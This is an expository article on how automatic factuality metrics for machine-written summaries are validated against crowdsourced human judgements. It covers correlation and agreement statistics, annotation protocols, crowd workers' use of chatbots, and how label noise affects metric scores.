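# Validating automatic factuality metrics against crowdsourced human judgements

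## What it means to validate a factuality metric

Automatic factuality metrics are programs that score or label a text for factual error. Developers run them mostly on machine-written summaries, but also on answers and biographies, because human checking is slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers to check machine-written biographies fact by fact, at a cost of about 4 US dollars per biography. Checking all 6,500 biographies they wanted to score would have cost 26,000 dollars. A program is far cheaper, but its scores are useful only if they track the errors a careful reader would find. Researchers test this by collecting human judgements of a set of texts, often from crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks through an online marketplace), and comparing the metric's output with those judgements, a process they call meta-evaluation.

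A bad metric can make a summarisation system worse as well as produce misleading results. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) notes that developers also use metrics to filter training data, choose the best of several candidate summaries and supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Errors that a metric misses can therefore persist in the system's summaries.

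### Consistent with the source, or true

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, use a short news report as their example. According to the report, a magnitude-4.8 earthquake struck north of the Italian city of Lucca, people felt it as far away as Milan and Florence, and there were no immediate reports of injuries or damage. Three sentences that a summariser might write about it:

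- An earthquake struck north of Lucca. (The report supports this.)
- An earthquake struck south of Lucca. (The report contradicts this.)
- An earthquake struck near Lucca, the birthplace of Puccini. (Nothing in the report supports the part about Puccini.)

Lucca is Puccini's birthplace, but most work on summaries would still count the mention as a factual error, because it defines a factual error as a statement that the source document contradicts or does not support. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) calls such a summary "accurate but inconsistent". *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) supplied the usual names for the two kinds of error. The wrong direction is an intrinsic hallucination, and the added composer is an extrinsic one. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. Huang and colleagues classify a summary's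 claim of seven dead and more than 100 injured as unsupported content, though a reader could fairly hold that the source's "no immediate reports of injuries" contradicts it.

The convention is to penalise unsupported statements even when they are true, because an annotator can judge consistency from the document alone, whereas checking truth may take a web search. Laban and colleagues add that unsupported content is usually false, citing Maynez and colleagues, whose trained annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles against outside sources. Over 90% of the best system's hallucinations were erroneous, though that figure is probably too high, since a summary counted as factual only when all three annotators said it was. Awkwardly for the convention, the annotators also found unsupported content in 77% of the summaries that BBC journalists had written, about the same share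 as for the machines (73% to 79%). Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' sentences were true and left them out of the truth check.

Other studies test facts against the world, or against a stand-in for it. Min and colleagues treat a fact as correct if a chosen knowledge source, in their case Wikipedia, supports it, and they avoid appealing to a single global truth. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores answers that must stick to a given document separately from answers that draw on general knowledge. The meaning of "consistency" also varies. Dai and colleagues point to one benchmark that excludes personal and social statements from it and another that does not. A metric validated under one of these definitions may not be valid under the others.

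### Kinds of metric

Word-overlap metrics count the words and short word sequences (n-grams) that a generated text shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE is the standard one for summaries and BLEU for translation. BERTScore, a later, related metric, measures similarity between learned word representations instead of counting exact matches.

Entailment metrics use a model trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another. Laban and colleagues run such a model on every pair of document sentence and summary sentence, keep the highest score for each summary sentence, and average these scores. In their worked example, three summary sentences receive 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67 and the faulty sentence can be identified by its low score. The model scored the summary 0.91 despite the faulty sentence when it was given the whole document and the whole summary at once.

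Question-answering metrics generate questions from the summary, answer them from the source document, and measure how well the answers match.

Claim-by-claim metrics split a text into short statements and check each one. For a response $y$ with a list of atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, Min and colleagues define

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

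and average $f$ over all prompts the system did not decline. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies in 2023. The formula ignores omissions, so a text with few facts can do well. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit that Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, examine, includes a metric that splits both the answer and a reference answer into claims, which lets it register missing facts too.

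An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to give a verdict directly. Cheng and colleagues average the verdicts of two judges from different companies, because models tend to favour their own output.

### The score table and its correlations

To validate any of these, researchers usually run $N$ summarisation systems on the same $M$ documents and arrange the summaries in a table with one row per system and one column per document. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) uses $X$ for the scores of one metric, $Y$ for those of a rival, and $Z$ for the human scores; $x_i^j$ is the first metric's score for system $i$ on document $j$. Here is an invented case with three systems and two documents.

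| System | X, doc 1 | X, doc 2 | X, mean | Y, doc 1 | Y, doc 2 | Y, mean | Z, doc 1 | Z, doc 2 | Z, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Three coefficients are in common use, all running from −1 to 1. Pearson's measures how close the paired scores lie to a straight line:

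$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(z_i-\bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i-\bar{z})^2}}$$

Spearman's is Pearson's formula applied to ranks, so only the order of the scores matters. Kendall's goes through every pair of items, subtracts the number of pairs that the two sets of scores order differently from the number they order alike, and divides by the total number of pairs. (Tied scores, common with five-point human ratings, need a correction.)

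Whichever coefficient a researcher picks, there remains the matter of what to feed into it. System-level correlation averages each row first and then correlates the $N$ averages:

$$r_{\text{SYS}}(X,Z) = \mathrm{Corr}\left(\left\{\left(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_j x_i^j,\ \tfrac{1}{M}\sum_j z_i^j\right)\right\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

Summary-level correlation works within each document and averages the results:

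$$r_{\text{SUM}}(X,Z) = \tfrac{1}{M}\sum_j \mathrm{Corr}\left(\left\{(x_i^j, z_i^j)\right\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

Some studies instead pool all $N \times M$ summaries into one correlation and use the same name for it.

System-level and summary-level correlations can disagree badly. In the table above, X's averages rank the systems in the same order as the human averages, so its system-level Kendall correlation is 1. But on document 1, system B has the highest X score and the lowest human score, and X does no better on document 2, so its summary-level correlation is −0.33. Y has a correlation of 1 at summary level but only 0.33 at system level. X would therefore suit someone choosing which summariser to deploy, while Y would suit someone filtering out individual bad summaries. Real tables are larger, but they can still contain few systems. The three datasets that Deutsch and colleagues analyse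 have 58, 16 and 25 systems, so a system-level correlation on the smallest uses only 16 points.

### Why overlap metrics prompted the work

ROUGE had long been the default metric for summarisation. According to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020), repeated findings of weak correlation with human judgement did not reduce the use of such metrics, because no feasible alternative existed. Factual errors made this weakness harder to accept. Huang and colleagues give the example of "I am having vacation in Hawaii" and "I am not having vacation in Hawaii". If one is the reference for the other, the single-word ROUGE F1 score, which balances precision and recall, is 12/13, or 0.92, even though the sentences have opposite meanings. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, a 2020 paper that introduced a question-answering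 metric, attributes the problem to weighting every part of the text equally and to relying on reference summaries when most datasets contain only one per document.

Older summarisers mostly copied sentences, while the neural systems of the late 2010s wrote new ones, and *FEQA* (2020) found that factual errors grow more frequent as summaries copy less. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, read 200 summaries from neural systems and found consistency problems in 60. They also had five people rate each of the summaries that 13 systems produced for 100 news articles. Pearson correlation between ROUGE and the consistency ratings was between 0.03 and 0.08, and extra reference summaries did not raise it. A year later, Maynez and colleagues compared several kinds of metric. Spearman correlation with human judgements of consistency was below 0.20 for ROUGE and BERTScore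 and 0.43 for an entailment model, but only 0.04 for a question-answering metric, so a more elaborate method did not always correlate better. The entailment model's correlation fell to 0.26 when people judged whether summaries were true in the world.

Those results reflect the systems and metrics of their time, and overlap metrics do not fail everywhere. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of machine-written hotel highlights, simple statistical metrics and entailment both correlated moderately with human judgement, while LLM judges proved unreliable. However, the study reports that the crowdsourced annotations used to test the LLM judges were poor, which may partly explain this finding.

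### Labels, balanced accuracy and kappa

Many datasets hold a yes-or-no label for each text in place of a rating. A metric with a continuous score then needs a threshold, and the obvious measure, the share of correct labels, misleads when one label is rare. In the six datasets that Laban and colleagues combined, the share of consistent summaries runs from about 7% to 91%. They therefore use balanced accuracy:

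$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

$TP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of consistent texts that the metric labels correctly and incorrectly, respectively. $TN$ and $FP$ are the same counts for inconsistent texts. A program that labels every text "consistent" has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Cheng and colleagues' test of LLM judges shows how much the choice of measure matters. Their percentages imply that human raters found 252 of 320 responses fully grounded in the source document and 68 not. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the original prompt, had the highest plain accuracy of the judges tested, 80.9%, but caught only 10 of the 68. GPT-5, with a revised prompt, was 71.6% accurate and caught 46. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, works out at 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 70% for GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues selected judges on macro-F1, which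 also weights the classes equally, and GPT-5 was one of the two they chose.

Rare labels distort agreement between people in the same way. Suppose two annotators label 100 summaries. Both choose "consistent" for 85 and "inconsistent" for 5, and they split on the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90%. But each uses "consistent" 90% of the time, so two people labelling at random at those rates would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieve:

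$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

If they had agreed on 45 summaries of each kind and split the remaining 10 evenly, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.80, with the same 90% raw agreement. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It also allows for missing judgements and can count small disagreements on a rating scale less than large ones. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long documents, reports a majority agreement rate of 92% and an alpha of 0.61 for the same human labels of factual consistency.

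Kappa can also measure how well a metric agrees with people. The best LLM judge in *DocScope* reached a kappa of 0.88 against the human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, stresses that kappa and correlation cannot replace each other. If a judge rates every item exactly one point lower than people do, its ratings correlate perfectly with the human ratings but never match them.

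### Better than nothing, or better than a rival

A published correlation may answer either of two questions, and readers easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other. The first is whether the metric follows human judgement at all, meaning $r(X,Z) > 0$. The second is whether it does so better than another metric, meaning $r(X,Z) > r(Y,Z)$.

*Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of machine-written summaries of clinical trials, compared three entailment-based scores with human ratings of faithfulness on 51 texts. The best score had a Spearman correlation of 0.30 with the ratings (p = 0.03), so there is probably some relationship, though the correlation was weakest on unsupported claims. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.54. Another metric with a correlation of 0.20 or 0.40 on the same texts would fall well within that range.

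Developers usually need to know whether one metric is better than another, and showing this takes more evidence than showing that a single metric correlates with human judgements. Two metrics can each clearly correlate with human judgements while the difference between them is due to chance in which systems and documents were chosen. Comparing them requires a paired test, rather than a check of whether their confidence intervals overlap, because both correlations depend on the same human scores $Z$ and the metrics often make similar mistakes.

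## Experiments on how crowd workers are asked

Human scores depend on what the researcher asks, how much text each judgement covers and who answers. Most experiments on these choices use summaries of news articles from two datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail summaries are about three sentences long and tend to copy from the article. XSum summaries are single sentences, more freely worded, and contain more errors.

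### FRANK: one sentence at a time

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) used 250 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 250 from XSum. It collected existing systems' summaries of these articles, from five systems for CNN/DailyMail and four for XSum, for a total of 2,250 summaries. Three workers from the marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) judged each sentence in the context of the full summary. Each worker first answered whether the sentence was factual and, if not, chose one or more of seven kinds of error.

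The instructions explained the seven kinds without linguistic jargon. The examples below adapt those in the FRANK paper. The source text reports that the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. It also reports that scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA before running trials, and that they think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year.

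| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine. |
| Entity | Who or what took part | The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Coreference | A pronoun points to the wrong thing or to nothing | They think a COVID-19 vaccine unlikely. (The summary names nobody who could be "they".) |
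| Discourse link | The order or causal link between statements | Scientists run trials, then sequence the virus. |
| Out of article | The source lacks the information | China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to check | The Ebola vaccine accepted have started. |

New workers took a tutorial that corrected their mistakes, and then had to score at least 85% on a test containing every kind of error. During the paid work, they also had to say which of three named entities each article did not mention. The researchers added altered sentences to the ends of some summaries as a further check. They made these by negating a statement, swapping a pronoun, scrambling the words or borrowing a sentence from another article. They blocked anyone who failed the entity question or got fewer than half of the altered sentences right. Pay was 50% above the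 average American minimum wage, with bonuses for scoring 60% or more on these checks and for completing ten annotations. The researchers blocked 30% of users when they offered no bonuses and under 10% when they did, but they do not describe assigning workers to the two arrangements at random.

Over 4,942 sentences, Fleiss' kappa for the yes-or-no question was 0.58, and on average 91% of workers agreed with the majority. The 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because with three workers and two possible answers it cannot fall below 67%. It means that one worker dissented on about 27% of the sentences. Workers agreed less about the kind of error, with a kappa of 0.39 even on sentences that all three considered wrong.

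One expert also labelled 201 sentences, and Cohen's kappa between the expert and the workers' majority label was 0.86. (The paper describes the sample as 20 summaries, but 201 sentences is about what all the summaries of 20 articles would contain.) With a sample this size, the true value is probably roughly between 0.8 and 0.9. Pagnoni and colleagues contrast the 0.86 with the 0.65 that Falke and colleagues (2019) obtained from three workers on other summaries. A majority can agree with an expert more than workers agree with one another, because workers seldom make the same careless mistake on the same sentence.

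Voting does not help when everyone tends to make the same mistake, and FRANK's workers tended to miss coreference errors. When two workers marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all in 69.7% of cases. Workers typically missed a pronoun that had the right gender and number but nothing in the summary to refer to. Someone who has just read the article fills in the missing name without noticing, and workers kept doing this even though the instructions described the problem. The altered sentences could not detect this either, since they contained swapped pronouns rather than missing names. As a result, a metric that correctly flags such a sentence loses credit whenever two of the three workers missed the error. This matters more for better systems, since coreference errors made up 10% of all the errors found but 33% of those in the CNN/DailyMail summaries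 by BART, one of the strongest systems in the study.

### Whole summaries or clauses

Pagnoni and colleagues switched to sentence-level ratings after a pilot in which workers rated whole summaries and agreed less. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared whole-summary ratings with clause-level judgements on longer texts, using 120 summaries, most of them over 200 words long, of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers. Some freelancers gave each summary an overall rating for faithfulness. Others marked every clause as supported or unsupported, and the score was the share of supported clauses. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators of the same summary averaged 14.0 for overall ratings and 7.8 for clause-based scores. For the stories alone, the figures were 18.5 and 6.8.

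The gap could also arise because different people did the two tasks, and because an average of many yes-or-no answers almost necessarily varies less than a single rating. A small spread is useful only if the scores still separate good summaries from bad ones. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, which is some evidence that they do. On the biomedical papers, the average uncertainty in a metric's Pearson correlation with human scores fell from 0.35 to 0.15 when the scores came from clause-level judgements. Those figures include only the uncertainty from the choice of annotators, and the choice of summaries would add more.

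Judging every clause takes a long time, but Krishna and colleagues found that scores based on a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries much as the full set did (Kendall correlation 0.78 to 0.89), although the spread between annotators grew by 30% to 40%. Highlighting the relevant source sentences, another common way to save effort, did not help much. Annotators judged 50 altered and 50 unaltered clauses with 93% accuracy without highlights and 92% with them, even when the researchers had picked the highlighted sentences by hand. Highlights sped up the first few clauses of each summary, but after that annotators knew the story well enough not to need them.

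### Ratings or rankings

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, asked workers to judge whole summaries and varied how the workers answered. On a Likert scale, a worker rates each summary from 1 to 5. In best-worst scaling, the worker sees all the summaries of one document and picks the most and the least consistent. The researchers added a ten-point Likert scale and a version of best-worst scaling in which workers also score the gap between best and worst on a three-point scale.

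The researchers drew 100 documents from each dataset and used summaries from the same four systems. Each block contained five documents with their 20 summaries. Three MTurk workers completed each block, and no worker could complete more than two blocks. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on individual summaries. For split-half reliability, the researchers divided the annotations into two groups and correlated the system scores from one group with those from the other.

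| Protocol | CNN/DailyMail, alpha | CNN/DailyMail, split-half | XSum, alpha | XSum, split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert, 5 points | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Likert, 10 points | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst with gap score | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that ranking is more reliable when summaries are of similar quality, as on CNN/DailyMail, and that ratings work about as well when quality varies widely, as on XSum. The average ratings on the five-point scale fit this explanation, since the best and worst systems were 0.16 points apart on CNN/DailyMail and 0.64 apart on XSum.

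The split-half figures are weak evidence, however, because each is a correlation across only four systems. Suppose workers answered at random, so that the two halves had nothing in common. For $n$ systems with normally distributed average scores, the correlation $r$ between the halves would then have the density

$$f(r) \propto (1-r^2)^{(n-4)/2}$$

With $n = 4$ the exponent is zero, so every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely. A single split of random answers would reach 0.88 or more about 6% of the time and 0.46 or more 27% of the time, and the two halves would rank the four systems in the same order 1 time in 24. If the four systems are treated as a sample of summarisers in general, the usual 95% interval runs from −0.90 to 0.99 for the Likert figure of 0.46 and from −0.54 to nearly 1 for the best-worst figure of 0.88. The difference between the protocols on CNN/DailyMail could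 therefore easily be due to chance.

Alpha is based on 400 summaries per dataset and is better evidence. It is higher for best-worst scaling than for the five-point scale on both datasets, though only slightly on XSum, and even the highest value is just 0.31. Part of the difference is probably because workers use rating scales differently. On CNN/DailyMail, two workers' ranges of ratings overlapped by 67% on average, so some workers used a different part of the scale from others. Ranking the summaries removes that problem.

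Tang and colleagues also counted how often workers gave the same summary different answers. On CNN/DailyMail, workers disagreed on 75% of summaries with best-worst scaling, 88% with a five-point scale and 96% with a ten-point scale. These percentages exaggerate the advantage of best-worst scaling, because it offers fewer possible answers. Three workers choosing at random would disagree on about 84% of summaries with best-worst scaling, 96% with a five-point scale and 99% with a ten-point scale.

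A week after finishing, 43 workers repeated their annotations, which they had not known they would be asked to do. Across 860 annotations, Likert ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points. Two random ratings on a five-point scale differ by 1.6 points on average, so workers were more consistent than chance, but not by much. A system's average rating can still be reliable because it draws on 300 ratings, but summary-level correlation is more affected because it uses only three ratings per summary.

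Best-worst scaling also only compares summaries with each other, a limitation that reliability figures don't reflect. A worker who sees four faithful summaries must still pick one as the worst. The answers therefore don't show how many summaries contain an error, and they can't provide the yes-or-no labels required to calculate balanced accuracy.

### Crowd workers and experts

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest direct comparison of crowd workers with experts. Five MTurk workers and three people who had written research papers on summarisation rated the same 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems from 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Everyone followed the same instructions and scored coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. Each worker had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%. The correlation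 between the average worker score and the average expert score was close to zero.

The workers seem to have gone wrong by forming an overall impression of each summary and applying it to all four scales. One summary, about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, stated that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and the workers gave it 3.4. Another summary repeated itself ("caught on camera camera camera") but had its facts right. The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8.

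The near-zero correlation is hard to interpret for consistency. Fabbri and colleagues report only one correlation, with none for consistency alone, and the experts gave most of the systems an average consistency score above 4.6 out of 5, which leaves little variation to track. The experts' agreement also changed between rounds. Their alpha was 0.41 in the first round, below the crowd's 0.49, and rose to 0.71 after a second, in which they revisited scores that were far from a colleague's and could see what the others had given. The researchers encouraged them to stay critical, but people who can see each other's scores will probably converge whether or not their scores become more accurate.

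FRANK and SummEval used the same marketplace and had one dataset in common, but FRANK's workers agreed closely with an expert and SummEval's did not. FRANK trained, tested and monitored its workers and asked them one yes-or-no question about one sentence. SummEval relied on workers' track records and asked for four ratings of a whole summary. No experiment has changed these features one at a time on the same texts, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. From the clause experiments, I would guess that the unit of text being judged matters a good deal, but training may matter more.

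Krishna and colleagues gave different groups similar tests of whether clauses from summaries of the science-fiction stories were supported, after altering half of the clauses by negating a statement or swapping a name. MTurk workers with the site's "Master's" qualification were right 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience, hired through Upwork for at least $15 an hour, were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The stories are about 5,000 words long, so willingness to read may explain as much of the gap as skill does. The researchers had also interviewed nine freelancers and kept the six who scored 85% or better, so selection explains part of the 90% if that figure covers only those six.

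A similar gap appears outside summarisation. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) studied text classification in general and found that crowd workers agreed with the human coders less than the coders agreed with each other. The crowd also disagreed more often on ambiguous texts.

### Why agreement does not prove correctness

Researchers rarely have the right answers to check workers against, so they often select workers for agreement. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, gave 200 experienced MTurk workers a qualification test on three summaries. An attention check eliminated 62, and only 26 of the others made at most one mistake on the rest of the test. Of those 26, 12 finished ten more tasks meant to test their stamina. The search cost 514 dollars, or about 43 dollars for each worker found.

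The 12 workers then received a new task, scoring how much information a summary shared with a reference summary. Eight completed it, with an alpha of 0.53. Among 276 unscreened workers, alpha was 0.08, and excluding those who had answered too fast to have read the text barely changed it. So the screening found workers who agreed with each other. But on a sample of 50 questions, the Spearman correlation between their scores and the experts' was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.65. The task concerned shared content, not factual error, and the interval is too wide to show that the workers were wrong, but their agreement with each other doesn't show that they were right.

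A little algebra shows what agreement can and cannot establish. Suppose half of the items contain an error, and two workers each judge any item correctly with probability $a$, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, and chance agreement is one half, so

$$\kappa = \frac{a^2 + (1-a)^2 - 0.5}{0.5} = (2a-1)^2$$

An accuracy of 62% gives a kappa of 0.06, and 90% gives 0.64. Krishna and colleagues observed somewhat higher values, 0.15 and 0.71, as one would expect if some clauses were hard for everybody. The formula gives the same kappa for $a = 0.9$ and $a = 0.1$, so two workers who misread the instructions and reversed all their answers would agree as well as two workers who answered with 90% accuracy.

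The formula doesn't work when workers make the same errors. For example, if every worker overlooks missing antecedents, they will all agree on the sentences with that problem and all be wrong. An assertive tone may also cause shared errors. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites earlier work showing that an assertive style skews how many factual errors people think a response contains.

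Modest agreement between workers also does not prove that their combined labels are bad. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), workers from Prolific, a marketplace aimed at academic researchers, labelled German-language TikTok material for hate speech. Their alpha was 0.43 to 0.49, about the same as that of SummEval's crowd. But an independent expert who relabelled 120 items agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. This result may not carry over to factuality, because people may start with a more accurate idea of what counts as hate speech. The only way to tell whether the combined labels are good is to check some of them against answers from another source, such as planted errors or an expert's judgements.

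### Workers who use language models

FRANK, SummEval and the study of rankings all collected their labels before chatbots were widely available. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for chatbot use among 250 people who took an online survey about drones in July and August 2025. They suspected participants who both copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted using a model. In the basic version of the survey, 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk met at least one of these criteria. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people.

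The answers in this study were mostly opinions, some written out at length, whereas a factuality label is usually one click. For such labels, clicking without reading may be a bigger danger than copying answers from a chatbot. Only 67% of suspected chatbot users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, against 91% of the others, although current chatbots answer it easily. Xu and Malkin think some people pasted in the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading.

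Attempts to stop crowd workers from using AI had mixed results. When researchers disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, the number of suspected AI users fell from four in 50 to none in 50 with a polite request not to use AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

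Researchers have noticed the problem but have not agreed on how to detect it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowds. Of these, 44 had seen responses that they believed a model had written, and 28 of the 44 took unusually fast completion as a sign of this. That sign may be misleading, because suspected model users in the drone survey took longer than the other respondents (a median of 607 seconds against 372), though the difference was not statistically significant.

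When workers answer with a label, writing style can't show whether they copied it from a model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, point out that workers who copy from models will agree with each other, so they score well on ordinary agreement measures. They therefore collect a model's labels and measure only the agreement between workers that those labels cannot explain. Suppose the model labels two sentences "consistent". A worker gains a point for giving the same answer as a colleague on one sentence, and loses a point if that answer also matches the colleague's answer on the other. A worker who copies the model always answers "consistent", so the gains and losses cancel out on average. A worker who reads the sentences will sometimes spot an error that the model missed, and will match careful colleagues on that sentence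 more often than on others.

The method did well against simulated cheaters on two datasets of subjective labels. It depends on honest workers adding information beyond the model's answer, and it assumes that people are still better judges than the model. That assumption is getting weaker for factual consistency, and an honest worker who agrees with an accurate model would earn almost nothing. Labels copied from a model would be especially harmful when testing an LLM judge, because the test would partly measure the judge's agreement with a similar model.

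### Annotating long outputs

Language-model agents that search the web now write long research reports, which take far more work to check than a three-sentence summary. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators with master's degrees in computer science checked the complete records of 20 research runs, including the searches and other steps as well as the claims. This involved about 8,800 separate judgements and took 25 to 50 hours per pass. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.83 before they discussed their differences. Other audits of long outputs have found less agreement. Two people who labelled 300 claims for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.50 to 0.64, depending on the kind of label.

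Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) also measured accuracy in *DeepFact*. They recruited specialists at PhD level, had them propose research questions in fields where they had published, and let each choose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. The specialists judged claims against the wider scientific literature rather than a single source document. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four-fifths of these contained an error that the researchers had introduced. The specialists knew about the tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them. They judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Given the mix of claims, they must have missed between a quarter and a half of the planted errors.

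The researchers then had a model check the same reports. Wherever it disagreed with the current label, it had to submit evidence, which the specialist accepted or rejected. After four rounds with progressively stronger models, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. As in SummEval, the experts revised their labels after seeing another answer, but here the hidden claims show that the revisions made the labels more accurate.

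## Combining several annotators into one label

Researchers usually test a metric against one reference label per text, so they need a rule that turns several workers' answers into one. For yes-or-no answers the commonest rule is majority vote. It treats all workers as equally good and relies on them making their mistakes on different texts. Suppose three workers judge each summary, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

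$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

A majority of five would be right 94.2% of the time, and a majority of nine 98.0%.

### What label errors do to a perfect metric

Labels that are 89.6% correct may sound good enough, but they cause trouble when one label is rare. Take 1,000 summaries, of which 900 are consistent with their sources. The majority of three wrongly marks about 94 of the 900 as inconsistent and correctly marks about 90 of the other 100. More than half of the summaries labelled inconsistent are therefore fine. A perfect metric would disagree with the labels on all 94, and also on the ten errors that the workers missed. Its balanced accuracy would come out as

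$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{806.4}{816.8} + \frac{89.6}{183.2}\right) \approx 0.74$$

Some researchers require unanimity instead. Maynez and colleagues, for example, counted a summary as factual only when all three annotators said so. Unanimity moves errors from one class to the other, and the direction depends on which label needs all the votes. These are the expected results for the same 1,000 summaries and the same 80%-accurate workers:

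| Rule | Consistent summaries labelled inconsistent (of 900) | Inconsistent summaries labelled consistent (of 100) | Balanced accuracy of a perfect metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 180 | 20 | 64% |
| Majority of three | 94 | 10 | 74% |
| Majority of five | 52 | 6 | 82% |
| Majority of nine | 18 | 2 | 92% |
| "Consistent" needs all three | 439 | 1 | 59% |
| "Inconsistent" needs all three | 7 | 49 | 91% |

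In the last row, a perfect metric scores 91% even though the labels miss half of the errors. The score stays high because the 49 missed errors are a small share of the roughly 940 summaries labelled consistent, and the small group labelled inconsistent contains few false alarms. The same labels badly underestimate how often a summariser makes errors, giving a rate of 6% when the true rate is 10%, while majority vote gives 18%.

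Noisy labels don't necessarily put metrics in the wrong order. Let $p_c$ be the share of summaries labelled consistent that really are consistent, and $p_i$ the same share for inconsistent ones. If a metric's mistakes have nothing to do with the workers' mistakes, then

$$\text{BAcc}_{\text{observed}} - 0.5 = (p_c + p_i - 1)(\text{BAcc}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

With a majority vote of three annotators, the factor in brackets is 0.48. Two metrics with true balanced accuracies of 90% and 80% would score about 69% and 64%. The better metric still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 5, so a significance test is less likely to detect it.

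When workers judge sentences but the metric scores whole summaries, the sentence labels must also be combined into a summary label, which can add errors. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, labelled a summary incorrect if any of its sentences was. This rule follows from what a factual error is, but it means that one false alarm is enough to mislabel a correct summary. If each sentence label were independently right 89.6% of the time, a three-sentence summary with no errors would be labelled correct only 72% of the time.

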